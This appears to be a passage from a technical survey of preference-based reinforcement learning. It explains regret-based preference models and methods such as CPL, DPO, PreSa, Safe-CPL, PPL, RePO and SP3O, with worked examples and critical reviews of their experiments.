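If people judge clips by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return, the learner ends up using advantages as rewards. Knox and colleagues prove that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged if the advantages are exact. The highest reward in every state is then zero, so the best possible total is also zero, whatever the discount factor, and an agent achieves it only by taking an optimal action at every step. But errors in a learned $\hat A$ can bias the agent toward or away from ending the task. With the extra 5 in the grid, a step right followed by a step left earns 5 + 3 = 8, so an agent that maximizes its total never finishes. If every loop instead loses reward, the agent tries to end the task even where continuing would be better.

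Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of $\hat A$ in 1,080 training runs on small grids. Performance differed in only 75 of them, and in 73 of those the total for the best loop correctly predicted which use would do better. Including clips that continue after the task ends moved the highest value in each state closer to zero, but not all the way.

These results may explain why methods that assume partial return often work well even if people judge by regret. Advantages can also be easier to learn from than the true rewards, because each one already reflects an action's later consequences. In a test on 100 grids, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned faster from $\hat A$ than from the true reward function. However, that $\hat A$ came from 100,000 noiseless comparisons, far more than a typical human dataset contains. If people do judge by regret, the reinforcement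 learning is also unnecessary, because the greedy agent can act on $\hat A$ immediately.

### From advantages to action probabilities

Picking the action with the highest value is easy with four moves, but much harder when an action is a set of continuous motor commands or a whole written reply. $\hat A$ also may not be a valid optimal advantage function, whose highest value in each state must be exactly zero. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems by training a policy in place of $\hat A$.

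Their method, CPL, relies on *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, in which the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices random:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\big)\right].$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. An unlikely action has a very negative log-probability, so the agent gets a large bonus for taking it.

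In any one state, the agent chooses its probabilities to maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\big[Q^*(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a|s)\big].$$

At the best choice, the bracket has the same value for every action. If it were higher for one action, the agent could gain by taking that action slightly more often, which would also shrink the action's bonus. The common value of the bracket is the value of the state, so $Q^*(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi^*(a|s) = V^*(s)$. Rearranging gives

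$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a|s).$$

Hejna and colleagues credit this relationship to Brian Ziebart's work of 2010. It means that a learner who knows the optimal policy also knows the optimal advantages, and the reverse. They substitute it into the regret model and replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, so a segment's score becomes

$$f_\theta(\sigma) = \alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t),$$

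and the CPL loss is

$$L_{\text{CPL}}(\pi_\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \text{logistic}\big(f_\theta(\sigma^+) - f_\theta(\sigma^-)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\sigma^+$ is the segment the person chose and $\sigma^-$ is the other one. The loss contains only the policy's probabilities, so training is ordinary supervised learning. Training makes the actions in chosen segments more likely relative to those in rejected segments.

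If the optimal policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the temperature $\alpha$ is 1, the advantages are ln 0.8 = −0.22 and ln 0.2 = −1.61. They differ by 1.39, and logistic(1.39) is 0.8, so the model predicts that people prefer the first action 80% of the time. At this temperature, the predicted preference rates equal the policy's probabilities for the two actions.

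At lower temperatures, the policy favors the preferred action more strongly than the people it learns from do. With $\alpha = 0.1$, which Hejna and colleagues used for their robots, the model predicts an 80% preference for one action over another only when the policy is more than a million times as likely to choose it.

### A different zero point

The advantages in CPL include the bonus for randomness, so they differ from those in the original regret model. Suppose a state has only two actions, and they are equally good. In the original definition, both have an advantage of zero. In CPL, the optimal policy takes each half the time, so with $\alpha = 1$ both have an advantage of ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. Each action's value is lower than the state's value because the state's value includes the bonus for mixing the two.

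This affects comparisons between clips from different places. Suppose one clip shows a step along a corridor with only one possible move, and another shows a step at a fork where both paths are equally good. Neither agent could have done better, so the original model predicts an even split. The corridor step has a probability of 1 and an advantage of zero, so CPL predicts that people prefer it 67% of the time. People have no obvious reason to favor clips in which the agent had fewer good options. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the prediction falls to 52%, but the difference adds up over a long clip, and the prediction is back at 67% after ten such forks.

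With continuous actions, $\pi^*(a|s)$ is a probability density and can exceed 1. An action's advantage can then be positive and its regret negative, which the original definition also rules out.

### What limited data leave open

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy if people follow this version of the regret model and answer unlimited questions. The argument is short for one-step clips. A policy that matches every percentage must give each action the right log-probability, except perhaps for a constant added to all of them. That constant must be zero, because any other value would multiply every probability by the same factor, and the probabilities in each state would no longer sum to 1.

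This proof uses the exact choice probabilities, so it depends on the noise being logistic, whereas Knox and colleagues' identifiability theorem required only that people choose the clip with less regret more than half the time. The policy this proof guarantees is optimal for the maximum-entropy objective, so it still takes poor actions occasionally.

Hejna and colleagues also prove that CPL learns valid advantages for some reward function, however little data it has. This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because every policy is optimal for the reward $\alpha\log\pi(a|s)$, so even an untrained policy satisfies it.

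With limited data, the learned policy can put high probability on actions that never appear in a clip. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, where people compare only the first two and choose each equally often. A policy with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) fits these answers perfectly, but so does (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which usually takes an action that nobody has judged. Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 doesn't rule out the second policy, because any probability removed from the first two actions can go to the third.

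Their solution adapts a regularizer from Gaon An and colleagues, which multiplies the score of the rejected segment by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$L_{\text{CPL}(\lambda)}(\pi_\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \text{logistic}\big(f_\theta(\sigma^+) - \lambda f_\theta(\sigma^-)\big)\Big].$$

Raising the log-probabilities of both segments by the same amount doesn't change the original loss but lowers this one. In the three-action example with $\alpha = 1$, both policies have an original loss of 0.69 per comparison. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is 0.88 for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 1.43 for (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), so training now favors the first policy, which takes only actions people have seen.

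The regularizer distorts the fit slightly. If there are only two actions and people choose the first 80% of the time, the regularized loss is lowest when the policy takes that action about 83% of the time. The proof that CPL finds the optimal policy covers only the loss without the regularizer. Hejna and colleagues also start by training the policy to imitate all the clips, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

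### A reference policy and the link to DPO

In another variant, the agent pays a penalty for departing from a *reference policy* $\mu$, such as one that imitates the data, instead of getting a bonus for randomness. The same derivation then gives

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)},$$

and the loss uses these log-ratios in place of log-probabilities. This changes the zero point again. If all the actions in a state are equally good, the optimal policy simply copies the reference, so every advantage is zero and the problem with the fork disappears. If they aren't equally good, the better actions have positive advantages. In the example with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a reference of 0.5 for each gives advantages of 0.47 and −0.92, and people still prefer the first action 80% of the time.

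Hejna and colleagues show that direct preference optimization (DPO) is a special case of this variant. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes a language model on comparisons of replies without training a separate reward model. The prompt is the state, the whole reply is a single action, and the task ends after it. Each advantage is then $r(s,a) - V^*(s)$. Both replies answer the same prompt, so $V^*(s)$ cancels, and the loss for one comparison becomes

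$$-\log \text{logistic}\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+|s)}{\mu(a^+|s)} - \alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-|s)}{\mu(a^-|s)}\right),$$

which is the DPO loss. The cancellation also means that regret and partial return make the same predictions in this setting. DPO's success therefore isn't evidence that people judge by regret.

The two models differ again in multi-turn conversations, where an early reply affects what happens later. The reference-policy variant of CPL handles this by summing the log-ratios over all of the agent's turns. Hejna and colleagues suggested this variant for training chatbots, but in 2023 they knew of no dataset of comparisons between multi-turn conversations.

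Knox and colleagues interpret the training of ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2 in a related way. The developers fitted a score to comparisons of single replies, then trained the model to produce high-scoring replies, ignoring later turns. If the score is a reward, ignoring later turns needs a justification, and Knox and colleagues found none in the developers' papers. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already includes a reply's effect on later turns, so the procedure makes sense. But the score includes that effect only if the people comparing the replies considered how the conversation would continue.

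### Tests on simulated robots

The first experiments with CPL, from 2023, used six robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as opening a drawer and picking an object out of a bin. For each task, Hejna and colleagues collected 2,500 attempts by partly trained agents, which succeeded between 16% and 60% of the time, and cut the attempts into 64-step clips.

These tests used simulated comparisons instead of human ones. An expert agent with a 100% success rate supplied estimates of $V^*$, and the clip with less regret won each comparison. Regret was hard to estimate even with this expert. Hejna and colleagues tried several methods that are equivalent in theory, including the formula $\alpha\log\pi^*$ on which CPL relies, but the results disagreed in practice. They chose the formula for deterministic regret because its estimates usually agreed best with the others.

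The experiments compared CPL with three main alternatives. Supervised fine-tuning imitates all the clips and then only the preferred ones. P-IQL fits a reward function under partial return and then runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from stored data. Since the simulated answers follow regret, P-IQL in effect uses advantages as rewards. PPO, an algorithm common in language model training, also optimizes a learned reward, but it had 3.84 million more steps of simulator experience than the other methods.

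The "dense" datasets had 2,500 clips and a comparison for every pair. The "sparse" datasets had 20,000 clips and 10,000 comparisons. The agents received either exact positions or camera images as input. The success rates below are averages over the six tasks.

| Data | Fine-tuning | P-IQL | PPO | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, dense | 51.3% | 56.2% | 59.9% | 66.6% |
| Positions, sparse | 51.4% | 63.1% | 59.6% | 67.9% |
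| Images, dense | 53.3% | 61.5% | – | 64.5% |
| Images, sparse | 53.9% | 64.9% | – | 65.4% |

With position data, CPL did better than P-IQL on all six tasks when comparisons were dense and on five of six when they were sparse. With images and sparse comparisons, the two did almost equally well. On images, CPL also had fewer parameters (2.1 million against 9.6 million) and trained faster (10.2 hours against 16.5).

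CPL's largest lead came from data that would be hard to collect from people. Comparing every pair of 2,500 clips takes about 3.1 million answers. An efficient sorting method could produce the same ranking, but it would still need more than 24,000 answers, all correct. In a separate test with 5,000 clips, CPL improved on every task but one as the number of comparisons per clip rose, while P-IQL sometimes got worse. Hejna and colleagues suspect that P-IQL's reward model no longer fitted the answers well, since they had tuned it for fewer comparisons.

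The reported success rates are also the highest points of the learning curves, averaged over three or four training runs. A designer without a reliable way to test the agent during training might stop when its success rate is lower.

In CPL's robot experiments, the policy produced a target action, and its randomness had the same spread in every state. Leaving out constants, the log-probability of an action is then minus its squared distance from the target, so a clip scores well if its actions stay close to the policy's targets. A deviation of a given size always lowers the score by the same amount, whether the gripper is closing on an object or moving through empty air. The 2012 method of Wilson and colleagues has the same weakness.

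### A small test with human answers

Hejna and colleagues also used human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots, which Kim and colleagues had published in 2023. Each dataset that included expert behavior had 100 comparisons, and each dataset of an agent's past attempts had 500. That was too few for CPL to learn from directly, so they trained a model to predict which of two whole clips a person would prefer, used it to label many more pairs, and ran CPL on those labels. They reported scores as normalized returns.

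| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, with expert data | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, past attempts | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, with expert data | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, past attempts | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

The Preference Transformer also learns a reward and then runs reinforcement learning, but its reward model processes the clip as a sequence. CPL was clearly best on one dataset and clearly worst on another. Hejna and colleagues explain the bad result by noting that a single person had answered using rules planned in advance, so the answers may not have tracked regret. This is plausible but untested, and the same doubt makes it harder to credit the good result to the regret model. Errors by the model that labeled the extra pairs could also have helped or hurt CPL on any of the four datasets.

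Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that CPL assumes the learner knows how people discount later steps. Like the regret model, CPL also assumes that optimal behavior would follow each clip.

### Adding safety labels

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) uses CPL as one part of a larger method that also learns from safety labels. People compare clips by how well the agent does its task and label each clip as safe or unsafe. The two kinds of feedback can conflict, since a clip in which the agent is fast but reckless may win its comparison and still be labeled unsafe.

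Their method, PreSa, trains the policy with the reference-policy version of the CPL loss, subject to a constraint. Each clip gets a score for how much more likely its actions are under the new policy than under the reference policy $\mu$:

$$\psi(\sigma) = \beta\sum_t \gamma^t\big[\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) - \log\mu(a_t|s_t)\big].$$

The number $\beta$ sets the scale. A clip's score $\psi(\sigma)$ should be above the average score $z$ over all clips if the clip is safe, and below it if the clip is unsafe. With $y = 1$ for a safe label and $y = -1$ for an unsafe one, the constraint requires the average of $\text{logistic}\big(y(\psi(\sigma) - z)\big)$ to reach a threshold $\delta$. During training, a multiplier puts more weight on the constraint whenever the policy violates it. The method doesn't need a model of the reward or of the cost of unsafe behavior.

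Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on 17 simulated driving, flying and movement tasks, where a normalized cost below 1 counts as safe. PreSa met this standard on 14 tasks. A rival method that first learns reward and cost models, then runs constrained reinforcement learning, met it on four. PreSa's safety came with lower reward in two of the three groups of tasks. In one of these groups, PreSa had an average reward of 0.28 and an average cost of 0.29, compared with 0.53 and 1.71 for the rival.

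The simulated comparisons in these tests came from cumulative reward, not regret. Gong and colleagues justify this by noting that optimal advantages are a reshaped version of the reward and lead to the same policy. But reshaping also changes a clip's score by the difference in value between its start and its end, so it can change which clip is preferred. In the grid, partial return scores two steps toward the goal the same as two steps away from it, so CPL would treat the two directions as equally good. The problem is smaller in tasks like those tested, where rewards arrive at nearly every step, but the results still provide little evidence about the regret model.

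Gong and colleagues also collected human feedback for two simulated driving tasks. They trained PreSa on task comparisons and safety labels, and CPL on comparisons of overall performance. Human judges, who didn't know which method produced each drive, rated 85% of PreSa's drives as safe, against 77% of CPL's and 63% of the rival method's. CPL's drives scored 0.91 for task completion on a scale where PreSa's scored 1. This suggests that asking about safety separately helps, but with only ten drives per method in each of three training runs, the eight-point safety gap between PreSa and CPL could easily be due to chance.

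### Comparisons from a crowd

Separate safety labels may be unnecessary when many people with different goals all dislike the same dangers. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to extract the preferences that such a crowd shares. In one of their tasks, some simulated people want a robot to run fast and others want it to stand still, but all want it to stay out of certain areas.

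Fitting one reward function to everyone's answers mixes the shared concern for safety with the goals of the largest group. Lin and Brown instead use a neural network to summarize a set of one person's comparisons in a short code, $z'$. They then train a policy $\pi_\theta(a|s,z')$ with the CPL loss. Given each code, the policy behaves in a way that suits one type of person.

When a new task's reward doesn't account for safety, a second policy learns to choose a code at every step, and the first policy turns that code into an action. The agent can combine behaviors that different people like. Since all of these people avoided the same dangers, the combination should mostly avoid them too.

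Lin and Brown tested the method, Safe-CPL, on six simulated tasks. They scaled the results so that an agent trained with the true safety signal has a reward of 1, and an agent that ignores safety has a cost of 1. Safe-CPL averaged a reward of 0.92 and a cost of 0.02. Combining the new task's reward, with equal weight, with a reward function learned from the whole crowd gave a reward of 0.82 and a cost of 0.05. When one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others, Safe-CPL's results changed by less than 0.02, while those for the combined reward worsened by at least 0.1. But randomly flipping some of the answers made the agent less safe.

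A second version of the method, which assumes partial return and learns a reward for each code, performed almost the same, with a reward of 0.93 and a cost of 0.03. Each version learned from answers simulated with the preference model it assumes. The similar results suggest that the approach works with either kind of answer, but they don't show which kind a real crowd would give.

*Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset* (2026) applies contrastive preference learning to limited offline data with rare rewards. In this setting, a learned value function can greatly overestimate the value of situations that the data barely cover. The method avoids this by training the policy contrastively, without estimating values.

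### What the learner gives up

An advantage function or a policy describes what to do in one environment. It doesn't separate what people want from how the environment works, so the agent can't use it to work out a new plan when the environment changes. Knox and colleagues give this as a reason to learn a reward function instead. Their other reason is that a reward function lets the agent improve from long-term outcomes it experiences later.

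The three roads from the previous section show the difference. With a mud penalty of 2, the short, middle and long roads have returns of −9, −7 and −8, so the advantages of their first steps are −2, 0 and −1. Suppose a landslide forces a detour that adds four dry moves to the middle road, lowering its return to −11. A learner that knows the rewards can recalculate and switch to the long road, but one that knows only the advantages still takes the middle road.

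Using the advantages as rewards and planning again doesn't help. There are no choices after the first step, so every later step on the middle road has an advantage of zero, however many there are. The middle road's total stays at zero, and it still looks best. The learner would need new comparisons from people who know about the landslide.

Lin and Brown's method recovers some flexibility because it can apply behaviors that people have already approved to new goals. But those behaviors depend on the old environment and may not remain safe in a new one.

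Rewards can also be simpler than advantages. In the delivery task, the same six reward weights apply on any map, while the advantages depend on where every sheep, coin and roadblock is. A neural network can find patterns among the advantages, but it still has to learn from comparisons the values that a reward learner could calculate. If a designer can name the relevant features and expects the map to change, the extra computation in Algorithm 1 may well be worthwhile.

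## Regret measured against the policy that produced the clip

CPL and the original regret model both score an action as though the agent will behave optimally afterward, but the clips people compare often come from partly trained agents that don't behave optimally. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue that the score should reflect how the agent actually behaves after the action, and they redefine regret accordingly.

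### Two definitions of regret

Let $b$ be the *behavior policy*, the policy that produced the clip. The two definitions score an action as follows, with higher scores meaning less regret:

$$\text{original: } Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s), \qquad\quad \text{behavior-policy: } Q^{b}(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

Both definitions of regret compare the action with the best return available from the state. The original definition values the action by the most the agent could still achieve, $Q^*(s,a)$, while the behavior-policy definition uses what this particular agent can be expected to achieve, $Q^b(s,a)$. The difference, $Q^*(s,a) - Q^b(s,a)$, is the return the agent is expected to lose through later mistakes.

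The two definitions can rank clips in opposite orders. Suppose two agents start in the bottom row of the grid, four cells to the left of the goal, and each clip contains two moves. One agent moves right twice. After the clip ends, its policy takes it up to the top row, across and back down, so it reaches the goal in six more moves instead of two. The other agent moves up and then right, and after its clip ends it follows a shortest route to the goal.

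| Clip and move | $V^*$ | $Q^*$ | $Q^b$ | Original score | Behavior-policy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-right clip, first move | −4 | −4 | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| Right-right clip, second move | −3 | −3 | −7 | 0 | −4 |
| Up-right clip, first move | −4 | −6 | −6 | −2 | −2 |
| Up-right clip, second move | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are 0 and −2 under the original definition, so the right-right clip has an 88% chance of being preferred. They are −8 and −2 under the behavior-policy definition, which lowers that chance to about 0.2%.

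The detour wastes four moves but lowers the total by eight, because the term for each move in the clip includes everything that goes wrong later. Without discounting, a mistake just after a 64-step clip would count 64 times. The original definition counts each mistake in the clip once and excludes what happens afterwards.

The clip also doesn't show the detour, only two steps to the right that give no hint of it. People would have to know or guess how each agent continues for their answers to follow the behavior-policy definition. The closest human evidence, the virtual dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, suggests that their answers don't follow it. Workers rated the same step higher after bad behavior, although expecting more bad behavior should have lowered their ratings. But they may have been rewarding improvement.

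### Likelihood mismatch

People who take each agent's later behavior into account would prefer the up-right clip above. If both agents instead took shortest routes after their clips, these people would prefer the right-right clip. A learner without information about which agents produced the clips would get contradictory answers about identical moves.

Cho and colleagues call this problem *likelihood mismatch*. The learner treats a difference caused by the agents' policies as chance, so it assigns the wrong probabilities to people's answers. In their example, one state looks better than another when a poor agent passes through them, but worse when an optimal agent does. A learner that is given the policy behind each clip can account for both answers.

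The optimal advantage assumes optimal behavior only after each action, so Cho and colleagues go too far when they also argue that it implicitly treats every clip as the work of an optimal policy. A step left from three cells away has an optimal advantage of −2 whoever takes it, so the original score penalizes bad decisions inside a clip. If people judge clips this way, their answers don't depend on the behavior policy and no contradiction arises. Likelihood mismatch is therefore a problem only if people judge an action partly by how the same agent will continue, which Cho and colleagues did not test.

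### How the algorithm uses policy labels

Their algorithm, policy-labeled preference learning (PPL), builds on the maximum-entropy setting of CPL, where $A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$. In that setting, the loss from following $b$ instead of the optimal policy for one step is the average, over the actions that $b$ would choose, of

$$V^*(s) - \big[Q^*(s,a) - \alpha\log b(a|s)\big] = \alpha\big[\log b(a|s) - \log\pi^*(a|s)\big].$$

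The average of the bracket on the right is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* from $b$ to $\pi^*$. It is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. If the optimal policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and an agent picks each half the time, the divergence is 0.22.

Adding up these losses over the states that the agent will visit later gives

$$Q^b(s,a) - V^*(s) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a|s) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_b\left[\sum_{l\ge 1}\gamma^l\,\text{KL}\big(b(\cdot|s_l)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s_l)\big)\right].$$

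The first term is the CPL score, and the second is a penalty for the agent's later departures from optimal behavior. As with the original definition, potential-based shaping of the reward function does not change the result.

To calculate the penalty exactly, the learner would have to run the behavior policy again from every step of every clip. PPL instead treats the next $L$ steps of the clip as a single sample of what the policy does, drops the discount and divides by $L$. With a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, the score becomes

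$$f_\theta(\sigma,b) = \alpha\sum_t\left[\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})}{b(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})}\right].$$

With no look-ahead, this is CPL. The look-ahead pulls the learned policy toward the policy that produced the chosen clip and away from the one that produced the other clip. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the result therefore depends on the policies in the dataset, and that further improvement requires comparisons of clips from new policies.

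The *policy label* is $b(a|s)$, the probability with which the agent chose each action. Someone who generates clips with their own agent can store this number at every step with almost no extra effort. An old dataset may not contain it, and nobody can record it for a human driver.

When labels are missing, PPL assumes that the agent was certain to take each action it took. Then $b = 1$ and $\log b = 0$, so the behavior policy disappears from the score. The score becomes a sum of $\log\pi_\theta$ over the clip, as in CPL, except that later actions get more weight, up to twice that of the first.

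### Results on robot tasks

Cho and colleagues used the same six MetaWorld tasks as Hejna and colleagues, with 64-step clips. Some datasets came from one agent that succeeded about 50% of the time. Others also included clips from a second agent that succeeded about 20% of the time. Both kinds had dense and sparse versions, as in the CPL experiments. These are the success rates, averaged over the six tasks.

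| Data | Fine-tuning | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, dense | 58.4% | 62.7% | 50.9% | 68.2% |
| One agent, sparse | 55.4% | 68.7% | 51.1% | 71.7% |
| Two agents, dense | 42.7% | 52.3% | 34.1% | 57.5% |
| Two agents, sparse | 44.0% | 57.8% | 40.4% | 66.2% |

PPL had the best average on every dataset, with about 6% as many parameters as P-IQL, but P-IQL always did better at opening a door. Roughly half of PPL's lead over CPL came from picking an object out of a bin, where PPL succeeded 83.8% of the time on the sparse two-agent data and CPL succeeded 18.0% of the time.

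Most of PPL's lead over CPL must come from something other than avoiding likelihood mismatch, because a lead from that source should depend on mixing policies. PPL led by 23 to 26 points with two agents, but it already led by 17 to 21 points with one.

One possible explanation is the way Cho and colleagues prepared their data. On the original datasets of Hejna and colleagues, PPL averaged 65% with dense comparisons and 63% with sparse ones, while CPL averaged 64% and 62% when Cho and colleagues reran it. For the new datasets, Cho and colleagues kept the part of each attempt after the robot had succeeded, which Hejna and colleagues had cut, and used a less carefully trained critic to label the comparisons. CPL did much worse on this data, even when all of it came from one agent.

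The test without labels supports the same conclusion. With one agent, replacing the true labels with the assumption of certainty reduced performance only slightly, so the extra weight on later steps may explain much of the gain there. With two agents, performance dropped substantially, which is the best evidence that the labels themselves help.

Cho and colleagues also trained PPL from scratch on five tasks while it collected new clips, with labels available throughout. It performed about as well as PEBBLE, which learns a reward function under partial return and starts with unsupervised exploration. PPL needed about 9% as many parameters, but its results depended heavily on which clips were chosen for comparison.

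All the comparisons in these tests were simulated. Cho and colleagues used the labeling procedure of Hejna and colleagues, which picks the winner using an expert agent's value estimates, regardless of which agent produced the clip. Apart from errors in those estimates, the simulated answers follow the original definition of regret, so CPL's preference model matched the labels, but CPL still did worse. The experiments are evidence that PPL can train better policies, but not that people judge clips by behavior-policy regret.

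### Behavior-policy regret in language models

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* adapts PPL to text under the name RePO (regret-based preference optimization). RePO needs a different justification from PPL because text generation has no randomness in the environment that could be mistaken for a difference between policies. The next state is just the text so far plus the new words. The paper argues instead that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done differently. It cites psychological research on mental simulation and counterfactual thinking, but reports no experiment on how people compare replies.

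RePO adds the look-ahead term from PPL to the DPO score, which compares the trained model $\pi_\theta$ with the reference model $\mu$. For a reply of $T$ tokens $o_1,\dots,o_T$ (words or pieces of words), leaving out the text that each probability depends on, the score is

$$\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t)}{\mu(o_t)} \;+\; \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{t+l})}{b(o_{t+l})}.$$

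The first sum is the DPO score, and the loss is the usual one. A version called RePO_det sets $b$ to 1 when labels are missing, as PPL does.

The original definition would add nothing here, because CPL with a reference policy reduces to DPO for complete replies. The second sum comes from counting later mistakes against each token, and it gives much more weight to the end of a reply. In a 200-token reply, the log-probability of the last token counts almost seven times as much as that of the first.

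The paper tests RePO on two kinds of comparisons. For general requests, four Qwen models answered 16,000 prompts, and GPT-5-mini rated the answers. The best answer to each prompt was paired with a randomly chosen one from the rest. For mathematics, a program checked solutions against the known results and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. The table shows results for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard give win rates judged by other language models, and GSM8K and MATH give the percentage of problems solved. KTO, another alternative to DPO, learns from replies marked good or bad rather than from pairs.

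| Test and model size | DPO | KTO | RePO | RePO_det |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, 1.7B | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 | 35.0 |
| Arena-Hard, 1.7B | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 26.6 |
| Arena-Hard, 4B | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| GSM8K, 1.7B | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| GSM8K, 4B | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| MATH, 4B | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 | 65.7 |

RePO clearly beat DPO, but KTO, which doesn't use regret, often matched or beat RePO. The version without labels was nearly as good as the full one, so knowing the behavior policy explains little of the gain. The heavier weight on final tokens is a more likely cause, at least in mathematics, where a solution usually ends with its answer.

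The setup of the mathematics comparison also favored RePO. The researchers tuned the training settings only for RePO and RePO_det, which ended up with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. The 4B model solved 61.2% of MATH problems before training and only 56.7% after DPO, which suggests that the DPO settings were poor. RePO_det also raised an 8B Llama model's MATH score from 42.2% to 46.5%, but its GSM8K score fell from 82.0% to 80.4%.

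Another experiment tests whether RePO already favors complete solutions over unfinished ones. The researchers cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added comparisons in which the complete solution won. On GSM8K, this raised the 1.7B model's score with DPO from 72.6% to 77.7%, but left RePO's almost unchanged (80.5% and 80.3%). The paper concludes that RePO has this preference built in, which the extra weight on final tokens could also explain. However, DPO scores 77.3% without any added data in the paper's main comparison, so its apparent gain here may only reflect a weak starting point. A lemma gives a theoretical reason for the preference, but its proof reverses the sign of a quantity assumed to be nonnegative, so the conclusion doesn't follow as written.

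Like the PPL experiments, these test a training method. The comparisons came from a language model's ratings or an answer checker, so they can't show whether people think about regret when they compare replies.

### Forecasting the agent instead of the optimum

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object to the original regret model for a different reason: the person may not know what optimal behavior looks like. Their preference model drops $V^*$ altogether and asks only how well the agent in the clip will do. For a segment with $L$ state-action pairs, the score is

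$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1}r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\big[Q^{b}(s_L,a_L) + \xi\big],$$

where $\xi$ is the error in the person's forecast, which can be at most $\nu$ in either direction. The score adds the return that the person expects after the clip to the reward within it. (The paper also prints the regret model with its sign reversed, so that the clip with more regret would win, but this is presumably a misprint.)

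Assmus and colleagues consider this a weaker assumption, because a person can watch the agent and extrapolate without understanding everything that could happen under other policies. That is plausible for a walking robot, where a stumble is easier to foresee than the best possible gait. In the grid, however, people can easily see the shortest route but not foresee the coming detour. The agent also changes throughout training, so people would have to keep revising their forecasts.

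Like the score without a start value that Knox and colleagues considered, this one favors clips that start in better positions. If an agent almost always heads straight for the goal, the model gives a bump into the wall three cells from the goal a 73% chance of being preferred to a step toward the goal from five cells away. Under the original regret model, that chance is 27%.

The training algorithm, SP3O (segment pairwise proximal policy optimization), can tolerate these head starts because it averages over many random pairs. It repeats the following steps:

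1. The current policy produces several attempts at the task, and the algorithm cuts them into segments of length $L$ and pairs them at random.
2. It asks for $M$ judgments of each pair and uses the fraction $p$ that favor the first segment to estimate the difference in scores, $D = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. It makes the actions in a segment more likely if $D$ favors that segment and less likely if it doesn't, in proportion to the size of $D$. As in PPO, a limit keeps the new policy close to the one that produced the clips.
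4. After several such updates, the new policy produces the next batch of clips.

Where a clip starts doesn't depend on the actions in it, so the start states add noise to the updates but don't bias them. Assmus and colleagues prove that if the forecasts are accurate and the policy hasn't yet moved away from the one that produced the clips, the average update points in the direction that improves performance on the whole task. The method doesn't need a reward model or a learned value function.

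If people can watch $N$ time steps in total, the error in estimating the policy's value from segments is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu.$$

Longer segments increase the first term because they mean fewer comparisons, while shorter segments increase the second because they rely more on the person's forecast. With $\gamma = 0.99$, going from 5 steps to 50 reduces the weight on forecast errors from 0.96 to 0.61 but roughly triples the first term. In a simulated running task, the best segment length did increase with the number of steps available for comparison.

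Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three methods that use whole attempts: an online form of DPO, an earlier algorithm called P3O that SP3O generalizes, and ZPG, which learns by comparing slightly altered policies. They tried segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps on three simulated robots and repeated each run 100 times. With the longest attempts, SP3O outperformed all three methods on each robot for at least one segment length. They didn't include CPL or any other regret-based method.

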